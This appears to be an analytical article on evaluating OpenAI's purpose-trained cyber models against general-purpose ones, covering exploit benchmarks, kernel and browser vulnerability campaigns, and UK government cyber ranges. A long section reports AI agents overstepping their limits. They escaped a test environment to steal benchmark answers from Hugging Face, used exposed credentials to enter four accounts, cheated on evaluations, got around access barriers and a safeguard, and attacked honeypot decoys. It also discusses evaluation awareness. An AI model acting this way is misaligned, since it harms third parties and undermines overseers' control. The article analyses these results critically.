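GPT-5.6-Cyber found the two V8 flaws that OpenAI described in August. Together, they let an attacker escape the V8 sandbox. V8 compiles frequently run JavaScript into faster code and leaves out safety checks it classifies as unnecessary. One of the flaws, CVE-2026-15903, caused V8 to leave out a check that was needed. OpenAI's researchers confirmed the findings and reported them to Google, which fixed the vulnerability.

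Google's fix is good evidence that the flaw was real, of a kind no benchmark score provides. But it doesn't show that GPT-5.6-Cyber needed its security training to find the flaw. Three weeks later, OpenAI reported that Astra, a general-purpose model, had found two V8 zero-days of its own. In tests led by human experts, Astra also built a chain of exploits that took over a computer when a hardened browser opened a file. OpenAI would have to run Sol on the same version of V8, with the same harness and budget, to show what GPT-5.6-Cyber's training contributed.

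OpenAI also credited GPT-5.6-Cyber with finding at least five flaws in a popular mobile operating system, three critical ones in a popular database, and, in a popular operating system kernel, more than 400 that could give a user extra privileges. It didn't name the products, presumably because the maintainers hadn't finished fixing the flaws, so these claims were impossible to check at the time.

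### The Linux campaign

In the October run on the Linux kernel, agents reproduced 1,724 flaws and built root exploits for 948 of them. This is the largest published demonstration of exploit-building by an AI system. OpenAI described the run in its post *A thousand fewer paths to root*. GPT-6 Cyber was central to the run, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、新型サイバーAI「GPT-6 Cyber」公開 Linuxの脆弱性1724件を発見* (2026).

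The agents worked on the latest kernel, and the target machines ran an ordinary desktop version of Linux with its standard protections on. Reproducing the flaws took 30 hours, according to Help Net Security. Besides the root exploits, the agents produced 291 proofs of concept that leak information from the kernel. OpenAI's researchers examined a sample of the exploits and found 10 techniques that neither they nor the outside kernel-exploit specialists they consulted had seen before. If the techniques are new, the agents can't have copied them from public write-ups.

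International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that 588 of the 948 flaws were previously unknown, which leaves 360. Help Net Security reported that when OpenAI finished its analysis after 10 days, the kernel's developers had already patched 61 of the flaws, and people were reporting and discussing another 299 in public. These also add up to 360, so OpenAI may have counted a flaw as known if it was already fixed or under public discussion by then. If so, other people were finding many of the same flaws at about the same time, and more than a third of the total would probably have come to light without OpenAI.

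The run cost $1,213,430 in API credits, or about $1,280 for each flaw exploited, including the money spent on searching and on bugs that led nowhere. The average rises to about $2,060 if only the 588 previously unknown flaws are counted. Neither figure includes the time researchers spent building the system and reviewing its output, which may be a large part of the real cost.

OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, using the same harness, produced exploits for 166 vulnerabilities. The company described GPT-6 Cyber's 948 as more than five times as many, according to ETV Bharat. Using the same harness removes one common confound, but the increase still combines the effects of GPT-6 Cyber's newer base model and its specialised security training, which Sol lacks.

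The ExploitGym scores suggest that the newer base contributed more than security training, but they can't show how much of the 948 is due to each. Improvements multiply across the stages of a campaign. If GPT-6 Cyber were about 1.8 times as good as Sol at each of finding, reproducing and exploiting flaws, it would produce nearly six times as many exploits. A fairly modest gain from either security training or the base could therefore make a large difference to the final count. Sol may also have refused some of the exploit work, depending on how OpenAI configured it.

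Running GPT-6 Astra on the same kernel would separate the effect of the newer base model from that of the security training. If Astra built 700 exploits, the newer base would explain most of the improvement over Sol, and the security training would have added about a third to Astra's total. If Astra built only 250, the training would explain most of the improvement. OpenAI would also need to count refusals, because Astra would score badly if it refused to write root exploits, however capable it was. A run with GPT-5.6-Cyber would show how much the older security training improved on Sol's 166.

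The maintainers' response is the best outside check so far. OpenAI sent them 304 critical findings with proposed patches, starting with the most serious flaws, as the Linux community had suggested. On 8 November Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, remarked on "various AI fixes" in a recent release and added that fixes were now arriving faster than new reports, which "sounds lovely if true". He was talking about AI-assisted work on the kernel generally, so his comment doesn't confirm OpenAI's numbers. A count of accepted patches that trace back to OpenAI's reports would be much better evidence, and should become possible as the fixes are published.

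### The Firefox campaign

OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's developer, rated as high severity. They also showed that 30 known flaws were more serious than anyone had reported. OpenAI sent Mozilla evidence, repeatable tests and proposed patches, and Mozilla has released fixes for many of the 81.

These results have better outside support than the Linux figures because Mozilla set the severity ratings itself. Brian Grinstead, a senior engineer on Firefox, said the browser entered 2026 as "one of the world's most hardened and scrutinized codebases". He said that several generations of frontier models had helped harden it further, but GPT-6 Cyber still found previously unknown high-severity flaws and helped Mozilla ship fixes to millions of users.

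GPT-6 Cyber may be able to find flaws that earlier models can't, but there are other possible explanations for its results. A second search often finds flaws the first one missed, even with the same model, because agents look in different places each time. The earlier searches may also have been shorter or used a simpler harness. Grinstead didn't say whether Mozilla had tried Astra, so his account is evidence that the newest models are better, but not that separate security training made the difference.

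The same uncertainty affects some of OpenAI's other findings. Its researchers built exploits for a critical flaw in Brotli, a widely used compression format, and in controlled tests its agents broke out of isolated virtual machines and ran code on the host computers. Both efforts used GPT-6 Cyber with other OpenAI models, and Help Net Security's account doesn't separate each model's contribution.

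Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) points out that every figure in the announcement comes from OpenAI's own tests. It also relays a report by the news site Crypto Briefing that Mozilla credited OpenAI in its security advisory for Firefox 159, but Bot Mutiny didn't check the advisory. If the report is right, Mozilla has publicly confirmed that it fixed flaws OpenAI reported. The credit alone wouldn't establish the total of 81, how many false reports Mozilla had to discard, or whether Astra could have found the same flaws.

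## Tests of penetration testing on running systems

An agent working on ExploitGym starts with a known flaw, but a penetration tester hired by the picture-preview company starts with a list of web addresses and a signed scope. The tester doesn't know whether any of the systems has a useful flaw. In the first hour, the tester might find a forgotten test server, an old login page and the previewer itself. Investigating any of them properly could take days, so the tester has to choose among them. If the caption bug lets the tester in, it gives control of one machine, which may hold no customer data. The tester must then find a way to the next machine despite security software designed to block the attempt.

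Irregular, the company that makes FrontierCyber, tests single skills and whole attacks separately. Its Atomic Challenges are short, well-defined tasks, such as exploiting one flaw. Its CyScenarioBench has 10 multi-stage attacks in which an agent must plan, adapt and recover from failures. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra averaged 100% on the short vulnerability tasks and 59% on the multi-stage attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 85% and 27%. The gap is good evidence that a model can excel at exploiting single flaws and still fail at a large share of full attacks, although the multi-stage attacks may also contain harder steps.

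Astra succeeded at least once in nine of the 10 scenarios, so its main weakness there was reliability. Astra scored 52% and Sol 51% on short evasion tasks, which involve getting past defensive measures. Evasion would matter more to a red team, which tries to go unnoticed, than to a penetration tester whose client knows the test is under way.

### Real products with no planted flaws

FrontierCyber is closer to a penetration test because its targets are real products. Irregular sets up phones, routers, databases and hosted software, generally with their normal defences, and doesn't add any flaws. Each challenge specifies the system, the goal and the starting position, including the agent's tools, credentials and budget. Some challenges put an image library inside a file-processing service similar to the preview company's. The agent chooses how to attack and proves success by recovering a hidden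 value that the system reveals only if the attack works.

Because no flaw is planted, nobody knows beforehand how hard a challenge is. Irregular estimates the difficulty from things like how closely other researchers have examined the product, what access the agent starts with and how many flaws it will probably need to combine. It sorts the challenges into Easy, Medium, Hard and Elite, then checks the estimates against models' results. An unsolved challenge is ambiguous because the model may have missed a flaw or the product may have had none within reach.

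Irregular therefore also records partial progress. On one phone it installed an app with a distinctive name that the browser has no legitimate way to learn. If the name appears in the reasoning of a model attacking through the browser, the model has probably got past a barrier, even if it never reaches the goal. Experts review such cases because a program can confirm a recovered secret but can't easily judge a partial attack.

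The table gives the share of challenges that each general-purpose model solved.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All 226 challenges | 34 solved (15%) | 86 solved (38%) |

Astra solved two and a half times as many challenges as Sol. Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so the difficulty estimates evidently don't match how hard the challenges are for these models, and a result for one band is weak evidence. Irregular also recommends judging a model on the whole suite.

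Astra also found several zero-days that Sol had missed. One was in a widely used open-source database and let an attacker run commands with the database server's privileges. Another was in a browser's JavaScript engine. Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox for that challenge, so an attacker would need a second flaw to take over an ordinary user's browser.

Scores are hard to compare over time because real products change. Makers patch flaws, and researchers publish new ones that a later model can look up or remember. Irregular says models should be compared at the same time and on the same snapshot, a fixed version of the whole benchmark. It tested Sol and Astra on the same snapshot but doesn't say whether it did so at the same time. It had already published *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, so Sol's runs may be older, but that probably doesn't explain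 a difference of 52 challenges.

### GPT-6 Cyber against its base model

Irregular also compared GPT-6 Cyber with Astra on a larger set of 288 challenges. According to press accounts, GPT-6 Cyber solved 90 of them (31.3%) and Astra solved 96 (33.3%). Astra's 38% on the earlier set came from different challenges, so its lower score here doesn't mean that it got worse.

A gap of six challenges is too small to rank the two models. If both had a 32% chance of solving each challenge, luck alone would produce a gap at least this large more than half the time.

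Paired results, which show which model solved each challenge, would be more informative. Suppose Astra solved everything that GPT-6 Cyber solved, plus six more. All six disagreements would then favour Astra. Six tosses of a fair coin all land on the same side only about once in 32 tries, so this would be fairly good evidence that Astra is better. But if Astra alone solved 33 challenges and GPT-6 Cyber alone solved 27, the totals would still differ by six, and the evidence would be weak, because 60 tosses give a split at least that uneven about half the time. The models would then have different strengths, and a tester could benefit from using both.

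The result is compatible with OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Cyber is more skilled than Astra. If the two sets of results are treated as independent samples, GPT-6 Cyber could be anywhere from about 10 points worse to about six points better. On ExploitGym it solved about 14% more tasks than Astra. The same proportional gain here would put it at 38%, about five points ahead of Astra, which is just within that range. So the security training may have helped modestly on real products, but a large benefit is unlikely. If Astra refused any of the challenges, its score of 96 understates its skill, and the case that the security training added skill is even weaker.

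GPT-6 Cyber reportedly did better than Astra on sustained multi-step work. This could matter more to a penetration tester than the overall totals, since such work makes up most of a test. The evidence is weaker if someone noticed the pattern only after seeing the results, because 288 challenges can be grouped in many ways and each model will lead on some group by chance. The evidence would be stronger if GPT-6 Cyber also beat Astra's 59% on CyScenarioBench, which Irregular designed for multi-stage attacks before GPT-6 Cyber existed.

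Irregular runs its evaluations in cooperation with OpenAI, so it isn't fully independent. But its finding that OpenAI's specialised model trails the base model is more credible because OpenAI is unlikely to have chosen to advertise such a result.

### Web applications and remote servers

OpenAI's own tests favour GPT-6 Cyber more clearly. On one of them, a web penetration-testing benchmark, GPT-6 Cyber's recall was 40.3% and Astra's was 32%. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* describes the benchmark as black-box testing, which means the model had to work from the outside without source code, as hired testers often do.

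Recall, the share of the real flaws that a model finds, takes no account of false alarms, so a tester also needs to know the model's precision:

precision = real flaws found ÷ all flaws reported

In a set of applications with 100 flaws, GPT-6 Cyber would find about 40 and Astra about 32. But recall doesn't account for false alarms, so a model can reach 100% by reporting every page as vulnerable. Suppose, as an invented example, that GPT-6 Cyber submitted 100 reports to find its 40 flaws and Astra submitted 40 to find its 32. GPT-6 Cyber would then find eight more flaws but raise 52 more false alarms, which would take an engineer more than a week to dismiss at an hour each. If GPT-6 Cyber submitted only 45 reports, it would raise fewer false alarms than Astra and be the better choice for almost anyone.

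Calculating recall also requires a list of every flaw present, which exists only for applications where somebody planted or catalogued the flaws beforehand. If a model finds a real flaw missing from the list, the finding may earn no credit, or even count as a false alarm, unless a person checks it. If the score counts all flaws equally, a page that reveals a software version counts as much as one that reveals the customer database.

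Both models missed well over half of the flaws, so a company shouldn't take an empty report from either as evidence that its website is secure. Using both models might help. In the example with 100 flaws, they would find 72 between them if they never found the same one, but only 40 if GPT-6 Cyber found everything that Astra did.

RemoteExploitBench, another of OpenAI's tests, uses business software running on a server. According to Business Today, the targets include GitLab, which stores companies' source code, the database PostgreSQL, and Jenkins, which automates the building and testing of software. ETV Bharat reports that GPT-6 Cyber, which completed 95% of the tasks, failed only one, because it couldn't get an exploit to work remotely. If all tasks count equally, that one failure is 5% of the benchmark, which would therefore have about 20 tasks. A model with a true success rate of 80%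 would score at least 95% on 20 tasks about once in 14 tries, so GPT-6 Cyber's score is a rough estimate.

Astra with Daybreak Blue refused every task, so GPT-6 Cyber is the better choice for a tester who needs to prove that a client's Jenkins server is exploitable. Measuring Astra's skill requires tests with the refusals removed, and the UK government has run some.

### The UK government's simulated networks

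A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising attack and defence. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses ranges to test whether a model can carry out a whole attack alone. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that simulates a small, weakly defended company.

AISI has since built harder ranges. The hardest so far is Zero Energy, the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security, helped review its design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says the network has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no planted route in. Each model received only a goal, which was to take administrative control of the research division's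 Windows computers by recovering one administrator's password hash (a scrambled form of the password).

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it finished. Mathur reports that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives medians of $429 and 42.6 hours per successful run for GPT-6 Astra, and $168 and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI observed the models forming hypotheses, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools, which it had not seen on its earlier ranges.

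All the runs were against the same network. They are strong evidence that the Astra models can break that network reliably, but much weaker evidence about how many other networks the models could break.

Zero Energy was also easier than a well-defended real network. It had automated security software but no security team watching for intruders. AISI had turned off some of Windows' protections, including one for stored passwords, because they didn't work well in the simulation. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking in from outside. AISI compares this to "assumed compromise", a common arrangement in which penetration testers start as if an intruder had already got in. The runs are therefore still a fair test of the later part of the job. Sol presumably had the same access and still failed, so the error doesn't explain the difference between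 the models.

The three models named in AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, are all general-purpose, and AISI tested them with their cyber safeguards disabled. The results therefore don't show what security training adds on a range, although AISI had the purpose-trained GPT-5.4-Cyber available to evaluate as early as April. Running GPT-6 Cyber on the current version of Zero Energy wouldn't show much either, because GPT-6 Astra already completes every run and a better model could only be faster or cheaper. The next version should be more useful for this comparison, because AISI plans to isolate the network's parts more strongly and to test separate starting positions inside and outside it.

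General-purpose models are also improving rapidly. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks models can complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The next two models AISI reported on, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded that trend. At the February rate, general-purpose models would have become able to complete tasks about a third longer in the nine weeks between Astra and GPT-6 Cyber, which could cancel out a modest gain from security training.

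### What counts as a hardened target

Irregular found that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, and GPT-6 Cyber reportedly could not either. Yet OpenAI rates both models Critical for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's definition, a model qualifies for that rating if it can exploit new flaws in many hardened systems, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

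Both findings can be right, because "hardened" covers a wide range of defences. Zero Energy is hardened in that security specialists reviewed its design and AISI planted no weakness. Astra got through it given only a high-level goal, but nobody was defending it. Irregular's phrase "fully hardened" presumably describes targets with all their protections on, unlike the browser whose sandbox Irregular switched off. To call a model Critical, OpenAI doesn't have to show that it can beat every hardened target, and OpenAI might reasonably rate a model cautiously before the evidence is complete.

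Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of UK companies' networks without help, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees. But he said the Zero Energy result did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team.

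Haigh also expects open-weight models to reach Astra's level during 2027, because AISI estimates that they trail the best models by four to six months. This bears on the complaint that refusals mostly hinder defenders. If he is right, refusing intruders' requests currently denies them a real advantage, but may do so for less than a year.

### The mock power plant

Dragos, a company that protects industrial control systems, tested OpenAI's models in a laboratory resembling a power plant. Dragos's chief AI officer, Rob T. Lee, said the company told the model "almost nothing". The model had to distinguish the equipment that runs the plant from office computers. It then found two zero-days in engineering software that manages data for protective relays, which open a circuit breaker when the current becomes dangerous.

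Working out which systems matter is an important part of a penetration test, and the single-flaw benchmarks don't measure it. According to Lee, the two flaws expose the relays' settings and the logic that trips the breakers. An attacker could use this information to learn how the plant's protection works. Lee didn't claim that the model had opened a breaker or interrupted the power.

It is uncertain which model did this. ETV Bharat credits GPT-6 Cyber, but Lee refers only to "a frontier model" in the statement quoted by Help Net Security. OpenAI says that Dragos used Daybreak Red models, which could include GPT-5.6-Cyber. The evaluations were also meant to test OpenAI's safeguards, using requests that went from exploring the network to extracting sensitive data and taking unauthorised actions on devices. OpenAI refined the safeguards afterwards. The exercise wasn't a controlled comparison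 of skill, and Lee did not say how many attempts failed.

### Customers' accounts

Lee's statement is one of several customer statements that OpenAI published with its cyber models. Such statements are good evidence that something happened at least once, particularly when they include details that a third party could check. For instance, the maker of the relay software could confirm the two zero-days independently of Dragos. Brian Grinstead's account of the Firefox flaws is stronger evidence because Mozilla maintains the code.

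Statements like these are poor evidence of how often a model succeeds, because a customer whose trial found nothing is unlikely to appear in a launch announcement. Customers with early access may also be generous because they want to keep it. They do have relevant expertise. Jared Atkinson's company, SpecterOps, knows enough about attacking networks to have helped AISI build Zero Energy. But Atkinson praised GPT-5.6-Cyber for refusing less, not for being more skilled than Sol.

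OpenAI also lists Palo Alto Networks, Cisco and a company called Calif among GPT-6 Cyber's early users. The list shows that serious security teams think the model is worth trying. They might have chosen it for its skill, or because Astra with Daybreak Blue refuses the work they need done. A customer could distinguish between these explanations with little effort by giving GPT-6 Cyber and Astra the same authorised web test, removing the models' names from the reports, and having its own engineers count the real flaws, false alarms and refusals.

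## Whether the model stays within the authorised scope

A customer who gives GPT-6 Cyber and Astra the same web test should also read the logs to see what each model attacked. A long list of real flaws is a bad result if the model found some of them on a server the client had excluded.

### Misuse and overreach

Misuse means that the user has no right to attack the target, as when an intruder steals a Daybreak account and points the model at the picture-preview company. An agent overreaches when it exceeds the permission its user has. Suppose the company's own tester asks the agent to attack the preview service, and the agent finds a password there that also opens the payroll system, which is outside the authorised scope. If the agent logs in to payroll, the company has suffered an unauthorised break-in even though everyone involved was honest. OpenAI's safety overview for Astra makes a similar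 distinction between harmful actions due to misuse and those due to misalignment, where the model does something its user or developer didn't want.

Identity checks and signed agreements do little about overreach, since an agent can exceed the authorisation of even the most carefully vetted tester.

Reducing refusals makes overreach a bigger worry. OpenAI acknowledges that Sol still refuses some tests of live systems, so it might stop at the payroll login simply because payroll is live, rather than because it is out of scope. That refusal would protect payroll, but Sol would probably also refuse to test the live preview service, which the tester had permission to attack. A model trained to attack live systems on request lacks this accidental protection, so it has to keep track of which systems the scope covers and leave the others alone.

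The lost protection may have been weak anyway, because the agent writes the command for the payroll login itself, without a user asking for it, perhaps hours into a job it has already accepted. Refusing the job at the start is more dependable, because an agent that never begins can't exceed its scope, but authorised testers want to remove that refusal.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents working on ExploitGym in one of OpenAI's own tests seriously overstepped their scope by breaking into Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that it had reduced the models' refusals and switched off its usual classifiers to measure the most they could do. It had intended the test environment to be isolated, but the agents got out, inferred that Hugging Face might be storing solutions to the benchmark, and took some from the company's production database. OpenAI described them as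 "going to extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal". The agents also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services.

The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, which OpenAI never intended to release and has since deactivated. GPT-5.6-Cyber was not among them. OpenAI wrote on 28 July that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face, and it released GPT-5.6-Cyber 13 days later. The incident is still relevant because OpenAI built GPT-5.6-Cyber on Sol.

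With ordinary refusals in place, the agents might have declined the exploit tasks at the start and never looked for the answers. But Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that refusals also hindered Hugging Face's responders, who turned to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to analyse the attack.

Outside testers saw similar behaviour. Axios reported that every model AISI tested sometimes tried to cheat on AISI's security evaluations, and that Sol did so in 12.6% of tests. AISI defines cheating as taking an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action to achieve a task's goal.

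On 4 August OpenAI (2026) described two more incidents, separate from the Hugging Face break-in. In one, AISI was running agents on simulated networks, with internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. The instructions listed the networks that the agents could attack and several systems that they could not, but didn't specify how they were allowed to use the internet. AISI found 19 cases in which agents went beyond the test. Two involved Sol and the rest another lab's models. Both times, Sol used real outside services while looking for a way into the simulated network. AISI considered this unsanctioned because the services were outside the test's boundary and the task didn't require them, though it said the missing instruction may have contributed.

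In the other incident, the testers at Irregular told the models that they had no internet access, but had accidentally given them access through a misconfiguration. The name of a fictional target also happened to match a real domain, and a model broke into the real website, apparently treating it as part of the exercise.

A clearer scope might have changed what Sol did in AISI's test, but it would not have helped with Irregular's mistake, because the model seems to have thought it was within scope. A penetration tester could cause the same problem by mistyping an address or listing a server that another company has since taken over.

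### A decoy beside a hard problem

OpenAI developed ExploitGym Honeypot after the Hugging Face incident. A honeypot is a decoy that reveals who attacks it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company took some of the hardest ExploitGym problems and planted a second flag in the infrastructure around the assigned target. An agent is allowed to use the services there for their ordinary purpose, such as fetching software packages, but not to exploit them. Getting the second flag takes about as much work as solving one of the easier ExploitGym problems.

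The assigned problems are so hard that Astra solved them in only 1.3% of runs. Almost every agent fails repeatedly while a much easier decoy flag is close by. OpenAI holds that a well-aligned model leaves the decoy alone however often its legitimate attempts fail. It designed the test for cases where limits are unstated, such as when a tester's instructions don't mention the payroll system.

The table combines results that OpenAI published with Astra and with GPT-6 Cyber. Luna is a cheaper model in Sol's family.

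| Model | Type | Runs with unauthorised activity against a decoy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | General-purpose | 55.4%, and 59.6% in an updated version of the test |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | General-purpose | 19.7% in the updated version |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Purpose-trained, based on Sol | 5.51% |
| GPT-6 Astra | General-purpose | 0% in both versions |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Purpose-trained, based on Astra | 0.07%, and 0% with safety instructions |

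OpenAI tested the general-purpose models at maximum reasoning effort and without its production safeguards. It tested both cyber models without the safety instructions it uses in deployment. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6 Cyber, when given those instructions, left the out-of-scope service alone in every run.

In 10,000 runs without the instructions, GPT-5.6-Cyber would exploit a decoy about 551 times and GPT-6 Cyber about seven times. GPT-6 Cyber's base model, Astra, never attacked a decoy, so the newer base may account for most of the improvement over GPT-5.6-Cyber, as it did for exploit-building. The result suggests that OpenAI could train a model to refuse less without losing much of its base model's restraint.

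More surprisingly, GPT-5.6-Cyber appears to have attacked the decoys about a tenth as often as its base model, Sol, even though OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse less. OpenAI may have also trained the model to be more restrained, or it may have tested the two models on different problems or at different reasoning levels. The definition of a violation may also have differed, since Luna attacked a decoy in 19.7% of runs but succeeded in only 9.9%. A different definition can't explain most of the gap between GPT-5.6-Cyber and Sol, though, because Sol successfully attacked a decoy in 53% of its runs in the updated version.

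Comparisons within either set of results are more reliable than comparisons between the two sets, so the improvement from GPT-5.6-Cyber to GPT-6 Cyber is better established than the small difference between GPT-6 Cyber and Astra.

Refusals could also make Astra look more restrained than it is, because it would have had no reason to attack a decoy in runs where it declined the assigned problem. Astra solved some problems, so it didn't refuse them all, but a fair comparison of restraint would include only runs in which both models tried the assigned problem.

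### How much a zero can prove

A model that never attacks a decoy in a test may still do so occasionally. If its true violation rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no violations in *n* runs is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper bound on the true rate:

upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ number of runs

If a model stays within the authorised scope in all 100 test runs, its true violation rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3%. Extending the test to 10,000 runs without a violation would lower that bound to about 0.03%.

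Neither OpenAI's system card for Astra nor the reports of GPT-6 Cyber's results give the number of runs in the honeypot test. If GPT-6 Cyber's 0.07% violation rate without the instructions is a simple share of runs, OpenAI must have run that test at least 1,334 times, because even one violation in fewer runs would round to a higher rate. The rate could reflect, for example, one violation in 1,334 to 1,538 runs or two in 2,667 to 3,076.

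The number matters for judging whether the safety instructions helped. Suppose that OpenAI made the same number of runs with and without them:

| Runs in each condition | Violations without instructions | Upper bound from zero violations with instructions | Chance of zero if the instructions had no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,430 | 1 | 0.21% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 7 | 0.03% | 0.1% |

With about 1,430 runs, the drop from 0.07% to zero could easily be luck, but with 10,000 it would be strong evidence that the instructions work.

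The comparison with Astra has the same problem. OpenAI reports that Astra arguably tried to contact other agents in 0.2% of honeypot runs. That implies more than 400 runs, because even one such run in 400 would round to 0.3%. If there were only slightly more than 400, finding no attacks would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.75%, roughly ten times the rate observed for GPT-6 Cyber. Astra could therefore be more or less restrained than GPT-6 Cyber. Chance can't explain the gap between the two cyber models, though. Even with only 1,334 runs each, GPT-5.6-Cyber would have had about 73 violations and GPT-6 Cyber would have had one.

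These calculations assume independent runs, but all the runs use the same two planted services. A thousand attempts beside one package server are weaker evidence about a model's restraint than attempts beside a thousand different systems, so the real uncertainty is larger than the formula gives.

Grading errors also matter at such low rates. In a later test that gave Astra a simulated four-hour time budget, OpenAI's grader flagged one run as an attack on the honeypot, but a manual review found it was a false alarm. If GPT-6 Cyber's 0.07% comes from only one or two runs, a single grading error would change it considerably.

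Even a rate of 0.07% could matter to a customer who uses many agents. Over 1,000 independent runs, that rate would give about an even chance of at least one violation. At GPT-5.6-Cyber's rate, the customer could expect about 55 violations. Ordinary jobs may lead to fewer violations than OpenAI's nearly impossible problems, but a company network can contain far more than two systems that an agent should leave alone.

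### Whether the restraint carries over

A model could do well on the honeypot because OpenAI trained it on something similar. OpenAI responded to this objection when it revised Astra's system card in September, writing that it had not built honeypot training environments to target this test or to reproduce the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's training does penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks, and the honeypot measures whether that training carries over to an unfamiliar opportunity to do either. This is a reasonable answer for Astra, but it doesn't cover the further security training that OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber, which came out two months later.

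OpenAI also ran tests on Astra that it devised only after the model's training was complete. In one, an agent doing office work met a barrier such as an access-denied error. Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. In another, a second model had just rejected the agent's command as unsafe. Sol tried to get around the rejection in 5% of runs and Astra in none. Most of the barriers in the office test were low-stakes, but given the 19% rate, Astra's restraint seems to carry over only partly to new situations.

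A model might also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness and look for it in the chain of thought, the text a model writes while reasoning. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra mentioned being in a test in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning level and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo had only three days to evaluate the model and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw weren't substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

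OpenAI found more reasoning about grading and monitoring in the honeypot than in its simulations of ordinary coding work. Astra's reasoning was mostly about whether the task was intentionally impossible, while Sol's also covered how OpenAI had built the honeypot. Sol still attacked the decoys in more than half of its runs, so suspecting a test doesn't always make a model behave better. OpenAI notes that a model may act carelessly if it thinks it is in a toy environment. Evaluation awareness could therefore make a model look more or less restrained than it would be on a client's network.

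To get closer to real use, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models and simulated how Astra and Sol would have continued them. A monitoring system flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI removed the tasks on which either model had shown evaluation awareness, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

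That is better evidence than the honeypot gives on its own, but a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. Internal coding is also very different from penetration testing. Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials. This exception is worrying for penetration testing, where an agent is likely to come across passwords that open systems outside the scope.

Another objection is that a violation rate doesn't show how serious the violations were or why they happened. Reports of the launch don't describe GPT-6 Cyber's violations, which might all have been minor, or might have included taking full control of the decoy and collecting confidential files. A client would care a good deal about the difference, and a tester would want to know whether the agent had misunderstood the limits of its permission or ignored them.

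OpenAI described some of Astra's failures in the simulated coding tasks. In one, the user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a service's secret key and used it to read messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. In another, the user wanted to deploy unreviewed code, and Astra altered the safeguard that prevented this. Both are overreach, because Astra was doing the requested job but used access that nobody had clearly granted. Similar examples for GPT-6 Cyber would help testers decide which systems to put out of its reach.

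OpenAI acknowledges that finding no attacks on two planted services doesn't show that Astra will respect every boundary. OpenAI reports that, in AISI's simulated security challenges, Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, but in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Testers should therefore tell the agent what is off limits as well as what it may attack.

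Agents are more likely to exceed their authorised scope during long jobs. OpenAI tested this with dots, its always-on office agents, which run on Astra. Each dot worked through a series of tasks in which the limits changed, often without the user saying so. The rate of moderate scope violations was 8.6% with five tasks between the first and last, and 19.7% with ten. OpenAI saw no severe violations. In a separate test, dots responded correctly in all 17 cases where the user's permission explicitly changed partway through a task. A penetration test can last for days, and a client may remove a server from the scope halfway through, so the tester should tell the agent directly about every such change.

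Clear instructions can't correct a wrong address or guarantee that the agent obeys, so a tester who wants to protect the payroll system can also block the agent's network access to it. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI recommends sandboxing, reviewing the agent's actions, and human oversight of high-risk work. Even specialists can get the isolation wrong, as AISI did when it misconfigured a router in Zero Energy, so to check the block, the tester should try to reach the payroll system from the agent's machine before starting the agent.

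## Who gets access and what is monitored

The customer is responsible for blocking the agent's route to the payroll system. OpenAI's own controls start earlier, with deciding who may use the model, and also cover the account, the network connection and the record of the agent's work. A purpose-trained cyber model depends on these controls more than a general-purpose one does, because a model that completes 95% of advanced requests will stop very few intruders through its own refusals.

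### One company's application

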